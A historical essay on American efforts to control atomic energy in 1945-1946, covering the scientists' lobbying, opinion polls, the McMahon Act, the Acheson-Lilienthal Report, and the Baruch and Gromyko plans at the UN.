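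The scientists' main asset was that politicians and reporters wanted to meet them. The four main sites agreed to send people to Washington to see senators three times a week. Others briefed congressmen and journalists together, spoke on the radio and to citizens' groups, and wrote for magazines such as *Life*. They also asked supporters to write to Congress. On 23 October sixty scientists, educators and civic leaders sent a joint telegram against the bill. Two hundred people in the Los Angeles area, including Oppenheimer, responded with a letter supporting it, which they signed as "private citizens". Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown.

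Other organizations gave the campaign the large membership that the scientists lacked. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a federation of trade unions) supported civilian control. The National Committee on Atomic Information, set up in November 1945, supplied material to civic, religious, labour and educational bodies.

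In December 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. *One World or None*, a book of essays by Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others, came out in March 1946, cost a dollar and sold about 100,000 copies. In one chapter Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist who had inspected Hiroshima, imagined the same destruction in Manhattan. In the introduction, Compton wrote that the choice was between reorganising the world "so that wars cannot come again" and following a tradition of self-defence that would end in catastrophe.

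Einstein's name was the movement's best means of raising money. He chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, formed in 1946 for this purpose. His first appeal, in May, asked for $200,000, and the committee later set a goal of $1 million.

### No secret, no defence, world control

The movement's slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" Garisto calls it somewhat ambiguous, and "no secret" was the most ambiguous part. The federation's spokesmen meant that every country already knew the fundamental science and that the manufacturing methods would not stay secret for long. Truman had accepted the first point in his message to Congress on 3 October, quoted in Time's *International Heads Up*, which called the essential theory "already widely known". He did not accept that the United States should therefore disclose how it made the bomb.

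"No defence" meant that no army or air force could be sure of stopping every bomb, and that one bomb could destroy a city. The scientists argued that this made international control necessary, much as the Franck Report had.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because a country that cannot stop an attack may still deter one by threatening to retaliate, and the United States came to rely on such deterrence. The claim about secrecy has held up better, although the Soviet Union used stolen information to copy the American plutonium bomb for its first bomb. Manufacturing details were therefore useful, though they probably saved Soviet scientists only a year or two.

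### What the polls found

The public agreed with the scientists about the facts but not about what to do. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) compiled results from the Gallup organisation, *Fortune* magazine and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC). The dates below are publication dates.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who should control the secret of making atomic bombs? (Gallup, 27 October 1945) | United States 71%; UN Security Council 17%; no opinion 12% |
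| Can the United States keep the secret? (Gallup, 27 October) | No, others will develop bombs 65%; yes 22%; no opinion 13% |
| How soon will another country have a bomb without American help? (*Fortune*, 30 November) | Within about five years 66%; later 12%; never 5%; don't know 18% |
| What should the country rely on for its defence? (NORC, 24 November) | A world organisation able to prevent use of the bomb 48%; making better bombs than anyone else 43%; undecided 9% |
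| How great is the danger of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years? (NORC, 8 December) | Real 59%; slight 24%; none 10%; undecided 7% |

Gallup asked the same people both questions. The two answers, 71 and 65 per cent, add up to 136, so at least 36 per cent of respondents must have wanted to keep a secret that they did not think the country could keep. That position can make sense, because a lead of a few years may be worth having.

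Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a dissertation on opinion polls and arms control, found that poll answers depended heavily on whether the question mentioned the secret of the bomb. In March 1946, 72 per cent thought that the world organisation should pass and enforce a law against making atomic bombs anywhere, and 75 per cent wanted international teams to inspect any property in any country. But whenever a question tied international control to sharing the secret, a majority opposed it. Graham blames the advocates of control for never learning this. The evidence supports him at least on their slogan, which opened by mentioning the secret, the word most likely to lose them the argument.

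The scientists were also asking for action on a problem that few voters considered the most pressing. When Gallup asked in October 1945 what the country's most important problem would be in the coming year, 42 per cent named jobs and 2 per cent named control of the atomic bomb. Yet Eberhart (2020), in an article on surveys from the summer of 1946, reports that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb.

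### The McMahon bill and the spy scare

The May-Johnson bill was in trouble by November. May's committee had softened it in late October without satisfying the critics. In the Senate, as Gosling recounts, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan had delayed it with a parliamentary manoeuvre. John Snyder, one of Truman's officials, listed the bill's faults for the President, including its neglect of research into peaceful uses, and Truman withdrew his support. The scientists' protests helped delay the bill, but defeating it also required a powerful senator's opposition and doubts within the White House.

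A new Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, opened hearings on 27 November with scientists as its main witnesses. Condon advised the committee, and its members took what amounted to a course in physics. McMahon's own bill, introduced on 20 December, gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners answerable to the President. They alone would produce bomb fuel, but would license other uses and have a duty to spread scientific information as well as control it. Penalties for leaks would be no heavier than under the existing Espionage Act. Any later international agreement would override the law, which was the provision the federation had most wanted.

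James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, objected in January that the bill gave the armed forces no formal link to the commission, but otherwise it met little resistance. Truman endorsed civilian control at the end of the month, and on 14 February even Patterson testified for it, though without enthusiasm.

Two days later news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring. The police had arrested 22 people in Ottawa on charges of passing secrets, including information about the bomb. (A Soviet cipher clerk had defected there the previous September with documents from his embassy.) Letters to Congress in favour of the McMahon bill almost stopped. Groves announced that Senate testimony and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had given away more in four weeks than had leaked during the whole war.

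The case was awkward for scientists who had been telling the country that there was no secret. It did not refute them, since a country able to steal or rediscover a secret will soon have it. But it gave their opponents a simple answer, that the United States should guard its knowledge better and trust physicists less. Suspicion also affected the movement itself. That summer the National Committee on Atomic Information dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, and Drueding concludes from FBI files that its executive wanted to remove any possible communist influence. Security investigations troubled many more scientists in the following years.

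On 12 March Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a military board. The commission would have had to consult the board on everything the board thought relevant to defence, and let it see all of the commission's business. The federation answered that military control broke with American tradition and that heavy secrecy would weaken the country by slowing its science. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington and won over General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, who favoured limits on the military's role. With this backing, Hogness and Vandenberg agreed on a narrower text. The board would deal only with military applications, and the commission would keep it "fully informed". The committee accepted this on 2 April, with McMahon abstaining. Some of the scientists' groups thought Hogness could have got more concessions.

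The rules on information changed more quietly and more completely. During April the section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The original bill had treated atomic information as open until the commission restricted it, and the new version reversed this. The federation's leaders decided to set aside their objections and help pass the bill. The Senate passed it by voice vote on 1 June. A New Zealand Press Association report described the bill as creating a government monopoly designed to work smoothly with any international control.

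The bill met stronger opposition in the House, where the Republican J. Parnell Thomas tried to delay it by citing an investigation of alleged subversives at Oak Ridge. The House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments, one of which put military men on the commission. The scientists telephoned, telegraphed and visited the members who were to reconcile the House and Senate versions, and got that amendment removed. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

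### What the Act contained

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Part-time commission; full-time administrator and deputy, who could be officers | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians, with a Military Liaison Committee |
| Information | Commission may keep anything secret | Open unless restricted | Secret unless released |
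| Heaviest penalty for leaks | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |
| International agreements | No provision | Override the law | Override the law |

The scientists got the civilian commission they had campaigned for. Lilienthal chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, and its five members included one physicist, Robert Bacher of Los Alamos. The President could still order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

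The scientists did much worse on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about making weapons, producing bomb fuel and using that fuel for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, whether or not they worked for the government. The Act allowed the death penalty for leaks meant to injure the United States, a harsher punishment than any in the bill that the scientists had defeated. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the National WWII Museum's claim that the Act relaxed restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge.

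The Act also barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. It made no exception for Britain, the wartime partner, and so ended the main example of the international cooperation its supporters had hoped to encourage. When Congress passed the Act, it did not know that Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill that their cooperation would continue. Early in 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb.

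### Bernstein's criticism

The historian Barton Bernstein has criticised the scientists for letting the domestic fight draw effort away from international control, which mattered more to most of them. The timing partly supports this criticism, since the federation was busy with amendments in the House in June and July 1946, when Baruch and Gromyko were presenting their plans at the United Nations. Drueding, who admires the movement, writes that the scientists were so absorbed in domestic legislation in early 1946 that they were grateful to leave the international plan to the State Department committee drafting what became the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Graham found no evidence that anyone in Truman's cabinet except Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, dealt directly with the groups lobbying for international control.

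The scientists saw domestic and international control as linked. They opposed the May-Johnson bill largely because they thought a law that looked military would ruin the chances of an international agreement. They also continued to work on international control. In November 1945 the federation's members in Washington began technical studies of how inspectors could detect weapons work at each stage of production. The War Department took over these studies in January 1946 and gave them to a committee that included Morrison and Bacher. In February a group of Columbia professors, including the physicist I. I. Rabi, called on the United States to stop making bombs while it negotiated. The Chicago scientists advised a group led by the international lawyer Quincy Wright, which in April published a draft treaty for a UN authority with the power to own and run mines and plants.

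The scientists also had far more influence over a bill than over a treaty. A congressman facing a vote may respond to telegrams from constituents, but American scientists had no such way to press Stalin. More campaigning might have changed what the United States offered, but it is difficult to see how it would have changed the Soviet reply.

Bernstein's point applies more strongly to the American public, whom the scientists could reach. In August 1945, before the campaign began, Gallup found that 73 per cent of Americans wanted the United States and Britain to keep the secret of the bomb to themselves. The figure dropped to 64 per cent in October. A year later, after the scientists' lectures, broadcasts and pamphlets, it was 75 per cent.

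## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report: international ownership of bomb fuel, 1946

While the scientists' federation was fighting over the domestic bill, five State Department consultants produced the most detailed plan for international control that scientists helped write. They concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from using their own atomic plants to make bombs, and proposed that an international body own the mines and plants. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among the five, but he shaped the plan more than anyone else.

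### The board of consultants

In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed to one in December. The United States then needed a proposal for the commission. On 7 January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, gave the problem to a committee under Acheson. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. They soon decided they could not discuss safeguards without a plan to apply them to, and on 23 January they appointed a board of consultants to write one.

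Lilienthal chaired the board. Besides Oppenheimer, its members were Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a chemist and vice-president of Monsanto; and Harry Winne, who ran engineering policy at General Electric. Most had spent their careers running large enterprises, which may be why the body they designed was more like an international company than a police force.

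Oppenheimer first had to teach some of the consultants nuclear physics. According to TIME's *The Eternal Apprentice*, he lectured to the non-scientists for ten days and went back over the lesson whenever somebody got lost. The magazine credits him with much of the writing and many of the ideas. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* also reports that the board followed his lead on its central proposal. The consultants toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos as well. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine* identifies their guide at Los Alamos as Louis Slotin, a physicist who died after a radiation accident there three months later. The consultants sought advice on inspection from the War Department committee that had taken over the federation's technical studies, so some of the younger scientists' work reached the plan after all.

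In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the official title of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) say they at first expected only to list the options and their weaknesses, but after a month agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They thought that others who studied the facts as closely would have a similar experience. This was optimistic, because the consultants were five Americans with full access to the project's secrets, and none of them had to answer to a rival government.

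The consultants gave Acheson's committee a first draft in early March, revised it twice, and signed the final text on 16 March. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, says the report went to the State Department in secret and quickly leaked. The department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, without adopting it as policy.

### The case against inspection alone

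The consultants first considered, then unanimously rejected, the treaty that most people had in mind, which would have banned atomic bombs, left each country free to develop atomic power, and sent inspectors to check compliance. Making reactor fuel and making bomb fuel involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector in a national plant would see nothing illegal in the equipment and would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product.

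The consultants thought no single checkpoint would be reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. By one estimate, 300 would be needed for a single diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question people of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to dislike this as much as anyone else.

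Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected. An operator who discovered a better way to separate isotopes would hide it, and an inspector cannot look for a kind of factory he has never heard of. To keep up, the inspectors' organisation would have to do its own research. But Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would join a body that only audited and policed. They compared its likely recruits to the agents who had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol.

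This worry about recruitment has not held up well. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency had by then found professionals to do inspections.

The argument about rivalry was stronger, and the consultants gave it the most weight. If two hostile countries both ran plutonium reactors under a treaty that forbade bombs, each would know that the other could start making weapons with equipment it already owned, and so each would have a reason to prepare in secret. Inspectors could report that they had found no violation, but they could not remove the fear of a future one. Their questions would also be a constant reminder that nobody trusted the host country.

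The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body could mine uranium or build plutonium reactors, anyone else who did either would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose. The consultants called such a violation a "red light". Inspectors would still have to look for secret mines and plants, but they would no longer have to prove anyone's intentions.

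International ownership works only if the list of things to control is short. The consultants were confident that it was, because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more common metal, can be turned into bomb fuel, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. Geologists told the consultants that rich deposits of either metal occur only under special conditions. The consultants wanted a scheme that would hold for a decade or two, and didn't promise that it would last longer.

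The report's assumptions about physics held up better than those about geology. The consultants wrote that nobody could sustain the fusion of light nuclei on earth for the foreseeable future, and six years later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would still have controlled hydrogen bombs. Wu notes that uranium later turned up in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. The consultants also thought that a secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to hide. They conceded that the great size of the Oak Ridge plants was "not a law of nature", and centrifuges have since made smaller plants possible.

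### The Atomic Development Authority

The international body would be called the Atomic Development Authority. It would belong to the United Nations but have its own charter, property and staff. The consultants divided atomic work into "dangerous" and "safe" activities to decide what the authority should run. They classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that fuel into a weapon.

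| Activity | Who would run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Authority | Supplies the raw material for all bomb fuel |
| Enriching uranium | Authority | Produces bomb fuel |
| Running plutonium-producing reactors and their separation plants | Authority | Produces bomb fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations and private bodies | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
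| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and private bodies, under licence | Too little material, and of the wrong kind |
| Running power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts on denatured fuel | Nations and private bodies, under licence and some supervision | Two or three years' work to turn the fuel into a few bombs |

The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium, and then own or lease every useful deposit. It would build and operate plants like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Since these would produce heat as well as bomb fuel, it would sell the host country steam or electricity and leave distribution to the local government.

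National reactors would depend on these plants for their fuel. Barnard and colleagues calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel. If atomic power became important, an international monopoly would therefore generate about half of it. The consultants wanted to leave as much as possible under national control, but this was still a great deal to ask of any government.

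The Authority would also study atomic explosives, and no one else would be allowed to. The consultants thought it would be dangerous for the Authority not to know what kinds of bomb were possible. Without this research, it could not tell when a new discovery had made a safe activity dangerous. They expected the division between safe and dangerous activities to change, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

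Under the licensing system, the Authority would lease fuel to a country but keep ownership of it. It would approve the reactor's design and might require fixed iron or lead parts, so that nobody could insert uranium to make plutonium. Its engineers would visit to help run the reactor and see everything an inspector needed to see. The consultants hoped countries would welcome these engineers more readily than policemen.

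The consultants were less sure how the Authority should investigate a place it had no licence to enter. One suggestion was to take its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the suspected country to let the Authority's people in. The consultants did not say what would happen if the country refused.

### What would happen if a country seized the plants

Each of the Authority's plants would be on some country's territory, and no UN guard could hold it against that country's army. The consultants admitted this and tried to ensure that a country would gain little by seizing plants. They wanted the charter to require that plants and stockpiles be spread among countries so that none had much more than its rivals, an arrangement they called a "strategic balance". No such balance existed in 1946, when all the large plants were in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*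 concedes that other countries' only protection was American goodwill or a secret programme of their own.

If a government sent troops into the Authority's reactor and separation plant on its soil, other countries would not need spies to find out what it was planning, because no lawful purpose could explain the act. The seizure would give the government only a limited advantage, because the Authority would have designed the plant to be as little use for bombs as possible, kept its stocks small, and denatured or diluted most of them. Rival countries could also take over similar plants within their own borders. The consultants estimated that the seizing country would need "a year or more" to make enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on a war.

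A first bomb could come much sooner. A reactor the size of Hanford's first could supply about fourteen Nagasaki-type cores a year, and a seized reactor would already have irradiated uranium in it. A government that had secretly prepared a design might therefore test a bomb within months. The consultants' estimate is plausible for a sizeable arsenal, provided the Authority had kept its stocks and plant output low.

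The warning would help other countries only if they used the time it gave them. The consultants wrote of "all possible measures of defense", and explained elsewhere that the United States could take over the plants on its territory and prepare for atomic war. A seizure would therefore probably have led to an arms race that the great powers entered on roughly equal terms. This is better than a surprise attack, and the consultants mainly promised protection against surprise. According to Wu, Acheson and Conant called the plan a "warning device".

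The plan included no punishment for the seizing country. The Department of Energy attributes the omission to a wish to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the American proposals, later insisted on penalties that no veto could block.

To maintain strategic balance, the Authority would have to build plants capable of making bomb fuel in countries that had none, including the Soviet Union. Anyone who shared Groves's low opinion of Soviet abilities would have seen this as giving away most of the American lead. The loss would have seemed smaller to those who accepted Bush and Conant's much shorter estimate of that lead.

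### Why denaturing failed

The consultants could let nations run power reactors only because they thought the fuel could be denatured. Denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element, which makes the fuel unsuitable for explosives but still usable in a reactor. Since chemistry cannot separate isotopes, a country that wanted to recover the bomb fuel would need a separation plant, smaller than Oak Ridge but still a serious undertaking.

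The report warned that better bomb designs might one day use denatured fuel. The idea of denaturing still caused confusion once it became public, and because of secrecy the consultants could not publish the technical details that might have cleared it up. Groves called together some of the project's leading scientists, and on 9 April the State Department released a statement by twelve people, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. The statement is preserved with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

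The signers estimated that a country would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs, or only months if it already had the plants. Denaturing certain fuels would make a bomb much weaker but not impossible. The signers still expected denaturing to help as part of the larger plan, but wrote that by itself it could not "eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare".

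The statement exposed a circularity. Denaturing was supposed to reduce the need for inspection, but nobody could count on even a year's delay without being reasonably sure that there were no hidden separation plants, which would require searching for them.

Wu wrote in 1972 that denaturing remained undemonstrated after twenty-five years. This is slightly too harsh for uranium, since diluting uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 does make it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again. But uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a reactor, so a power station using this fuel would produce new bomb material, which the consultants had hoped to prevent by keeping extra uranium out of national reactors. Denaturing works less well for plutonium, because the natural choice for diluting it, plutonium-240, is itself a nuclear explosive.

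According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, Oppenheimer's briefing baffled members of a congressional committee, who regretted that there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace. Baruch told the UN in June that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. It never became a major issue in the negotiations.

Without denaturing, the consultants' distinction between safe and dangerous activities no longer worked for power reactors. Either the Authority would have to own almost all power reactors, or countries would run their own under the kind of inspection the consultants had judged inadequate. Governments eventually chose to run their own reactors under inspection.

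### The stages of transition

In their first draft, the consultants wrote little about how to get from an American monopoly to international ownership, except that a survey of raw materials should come first. Acheson's committee wanted more detail on the transition. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted to know where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson saw the early stages as a test, in which bad faith by any country would stop the process before the United States had given up much.

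The consultants also distrusted the Soviet Union, but they thought it bad tactics to write that distrust into the plan. They wanted the stages to be negotiated so that the plan would not look American. In Wu's account, they gave in unhappily because someone else would have written the section if they had refused. The committee also argued about inspection. Conant and Groves thought the draft played it down too much, and McCloy wondered whether the plan might help open up Soviet society. Acheson replied that talks on atomic energy could not settle the wider quarrel with the Soviet Union.

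The committee's covering letter, Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, outlined four points at which the United States might release information.

| Point in the process | Information released |
|---|---|
| The UN and national legislatures debate the plan | Enough theory to judge whether it could work |
| Governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science |
| The Authority is ready to run industrial plants | The know-how to build and operate them |
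| The Authority is ready for research on explosives | How to construct a bomb |

The committee accepted that even the first disclosure could help a rival. A country otherwise able to arm itself within five years might save as much as a year, although the committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could move that fast. In December 1945 a panel of the project's leading scientists had sorted its secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep until there was effective international control. The information needed for the UN debate, however, included nothing from the last group and only about a third of the middle one, which the panel had recommended releasing in time anyway for the sake of American security.

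The Authority would take control of physical things in a similar order, first raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* makes control of the ore a precondition for everything else. In its early days the Authority could also set up laboratories, distribute radioactive tracers, and start accounting for what the American plants produced. None of these early steps would require the United States to give up a plant or a bomb.

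The consultants left the rest of the timetable to negotiation. No country would legally own atomic weapons once the plan was in full operation. But the consultants did not say when the United States would hand over or dismantle its existing bombs, or when it would transfer Oak Ridge, Hanford or the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Acheson's letter stated that the United States would have to stop making new bombs at some stage, but that neither proposing the plan nor setting up the Authority obliged it to do so.

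The consultants defended these gaps by arguing that the timing of the stages might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked once in place. Separating the two questions was reasonable in a technical study, but it put off the question of timing, which mattered most to the Soviet Union. The Soviets would have had to admit foreign geologists while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. The government sold the report to the public for twenty cents, so Soviet officials could also read the consultants' promise to Americans that the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position" with regard to atomic weapons if the plan collapsed during the transition.

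## The Baruch Plan and the United Nations negotiations, 1946-1949

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the Acheson-Lilienthal Report as an American proposal. Baruch changed it first, adding penalties that no veto could block. The Soviet Union answered with a plan to ban the bomb first and work out controls later. Delegates from twelve countries argued over the two plans in the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The commission adopted the American principles in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but no treaty followed.

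### Baruch's changes

Truman appointed Baruch, then 75, in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman soon regretted giving him the power to make policy, which undercut the State Department and the government's atomic experts. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He brought in friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy, and they spent the spring revising the report.

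Baruch presented the resulting plan on 14 June, at the Commission's first meeting in New York. He told the delegates they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005), a short retrospective, calls his plan revolutionary, though Baruch took its most radical idea, the Atomic Development Authority, from Oppenheimer and the other consultants.

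Baruch's main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences, including possessing a bomb illegally, separating bomb fuel and seizing one of the Authority's plants. A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought this left too little time for the Security Council to debate. He therefore wanted to stop the great powers from using their vetoes to protect a violator. He limited this demand to atomic energy and did not say what the penalties should be. Zaidi and Dafoe say the penalties could have included atomic attack, but Baruch's speech does not mention it.

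Baruch was also more favorable to private business. The consultants wanted the Authority to own or lease the ore, but he spoke only of bringing it under the Authority's "dominion", in whatever way suited each deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe take this to mean that private companies would do the mining and refining, though the speech is vaguer than that. The change mattered less than the new penalties, since the Commission later decided that the Authority need not own the mines.

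### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko replied on 19 June with a draft treaty. The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported home that the treaty's signatories would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and to destroy all stocks within three months. They would also have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a New Zealand newspaper report. Two UN committees would meanwhile work on exchanging scientific information and on ways to ensure that countries kept the agreement.

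| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; control of mines varies | Nations keep their mines and plants |
| Inspection | Searches for secret mines and plants; visits to licensed reactors | Much the same, with guaranteed access for inspectors | None in the treaty; a committee would study how to secure compliance |
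| Order of steps | Ore survey first, then plants, then explosives; the rest to be negotiated | Stages fixed in the charter, with the ore survey among the earliest | Ban and destruction first, control later |
| Punishment | None specified | Penalties fixed in the treaty | National laws; Security Council sanctions |
| Veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment | Veto stays |
| Existing bombs | No date for giving them up | Disposed of once control is working | Destroyed within three months |

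The weakness of Gromyko's plan was that nobody could check whether a country was building bombs in secret. Asked to explain, he replied that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. *Atomic Energy Control*, another newspaper report, adds that he expected the Security Council to impose any sanctions. A commentary in *Soviet's Proposal* (Otago Daily Times, 1946) objected that the Council was unlikely to approve inspections or sanctions, presumably because of the veto.

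Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe that Moscow did not expect its own plan to succeed and offered it mainly as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe say much the same of Washington, which they think had given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946.

### The order of steps, seen from Moscow

Staging is the order in which countries disclose information, admit inspectors and give up weapons. It determines who is worse off if an agreement collapses halfway. In November 1945, Vannevar Bush proposed that the United States give up its bombs only at the end of such a sequence, and Baruch kept to this in his plan.

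| Step | What the Soviet Union reveals or gives up | What the United States reveals or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Governments negotiate the treaty | Nothing | Enough science to explain its proposals |
| The Authority starts work and surveys ore | The position and size of its uranium deposits; access for foreign geologists | Its own ore data; other information the Authority needs |
| The Authority takes over dangerous plants | Any reactors and separation plants, and so the state of its bomb project | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the know-how to run them |
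| Control is fully working | The option of building a bomb | Its bombs, its bomb-making and full details of how to make them |

If the agreement had collapsed after the ore survey, the United States would still have had its bombs, plants and bombers, and would also have known where the Soviet Union got its uranium. The Soviet Union would have gained some science, much of it already in the official American account of 1945, and could not have taken back what it had revealed. American planners badly needed such information. They knew so little about Soviet industry that they struggled to choose bombing targets, and Groves's twenty-year forecast depended on a guess about Soviet ore. Washington could therefore have withdrawn at that point with a net gain, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

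They slightly overstate the case when they say that the United States would have given nothing in return at this stage. Baruch wanted information on ore everywhere to be "known to us all", which would have exposed the secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. But the exchange was still unequal, because the United States did not rely on hidden mines to protect it from attack.

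Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made this argument to Truman in a letter of July 1946, which became public in September. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The American cards were a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace said Washington was asking the Soviets to show both cards at once, and would then decide "whether we want to continue to play the game". Truman dismissed Wallace in September for publicly criticising his policy towards the Soviet Union.

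Wallace was right about the imbalance but wrong to suggest that Washington alone would decide when to move to the next stage. Baruch had said that the charter would fix the stages, or at least the means of moving between them. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission recommended that it decide for itself when each stage was complete. This would hardly have reassured Stalin, because the Commission decided by majority vote and most of its members sided with the United States.

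Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States instead. If it had collapsed after three months, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and learned nothing about the Soviet programme. The material loss would have been smaller than it sounded, because the country had only about seven bombs in January 1946 and one Hanford reactor could have replaced their cores in about six months. But few people in Washington knew how small the stockpile was. One military plan drawn up that January assumed there were 196 bombs.

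### What the scientists agreed on

By the end of July the delegates had made little progress with either plan. They asked the Commission's Scientific and Technical Committee, which had one scientist from each of the twelve countries, whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost every day in August, mostly informally, and adopted their report unanimously on 26 September. Their cautious conclusion, printed in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), was that they found no basis in "the available scientific facts for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible".

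It was still an achievement for Soviet and American scientists to agree on anything about the bomb that autumn. But the committee left out politics, recommended no particular system, and did not say whether governments would accept the controls it thought feasible. The Soviet member voted for the report with the reservation that the information was "limited and incomplete", which made most of the report's conclusions hypothetical. His reservation was reasonable, because the United States was still keeping its production methods secret. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any international control body would in reality probably be American.

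From October, delegates and experts went through the process from mine to reactor and asked what safeguards each stage needed. This work was more useful than the September report, and more divisive. The delegates and experts concluded that inspectors could watch mines and refineries well enough if they had guards, full access, and the means to weigh and analyse the material themselves. They found inspection unreliable at enrichment plants, large reactors and the chemical plants that extracted plutonium.

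The difficulty was in measuring what the experts called the material balance. An inspector checks for missing fuel by subtracting what leaves a plant and what remains inside from what entered. If the measurements are poor, a theft can go unnoticed. For example, a plant that makes 250 grams of plutonium a day makes about 91 kilograms a year, so an error of 7 per cent could conceal the loss of enough for a Nagasaki-type core. The experts therefore wanted the international agency to manage these plants itself. They added that this would be necessary even if the accounts were perfect, because the plants were dangerous in themselves.

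They also judged that the secret assembly of a bomb, unlike the production of its fuel, would be almost impossible to detect. The agency would need wide freedom to travel and to survey countries from the ground and the air. The technical work therefore supported the international management that the consultants had proposed, along with a degree of access that Stalin would not allow.

### The vote in December 1946

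In November the Commission decided to send a report to the Security Council by 31 December, when newly elected members would replace some of its existing ones. On 5 December the American delegation proposed principles to include in the report. Gromyko sent draft text on control in a telegram of 19 December, which the Wilson Center (1946) has published in translation. The next day the Commission accepted the American principles, and the Soviet delegation took no part in discussing the final draft.

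The other delegations still could not agree on the veto. Under the draft, a violator had no legal right, "by veto or otherwise", to escape the consequences. The drafting committee told the Commission that it had not agreed on those four words.

When the Commission met on 30 December, Gromyko objected that the report did not place control clearly under the Security Council, that it amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The Australian delegate suggested that members who disliked the report might abstain and list the passages they opposed. The Americans then pressed for a vote, and the report passed ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

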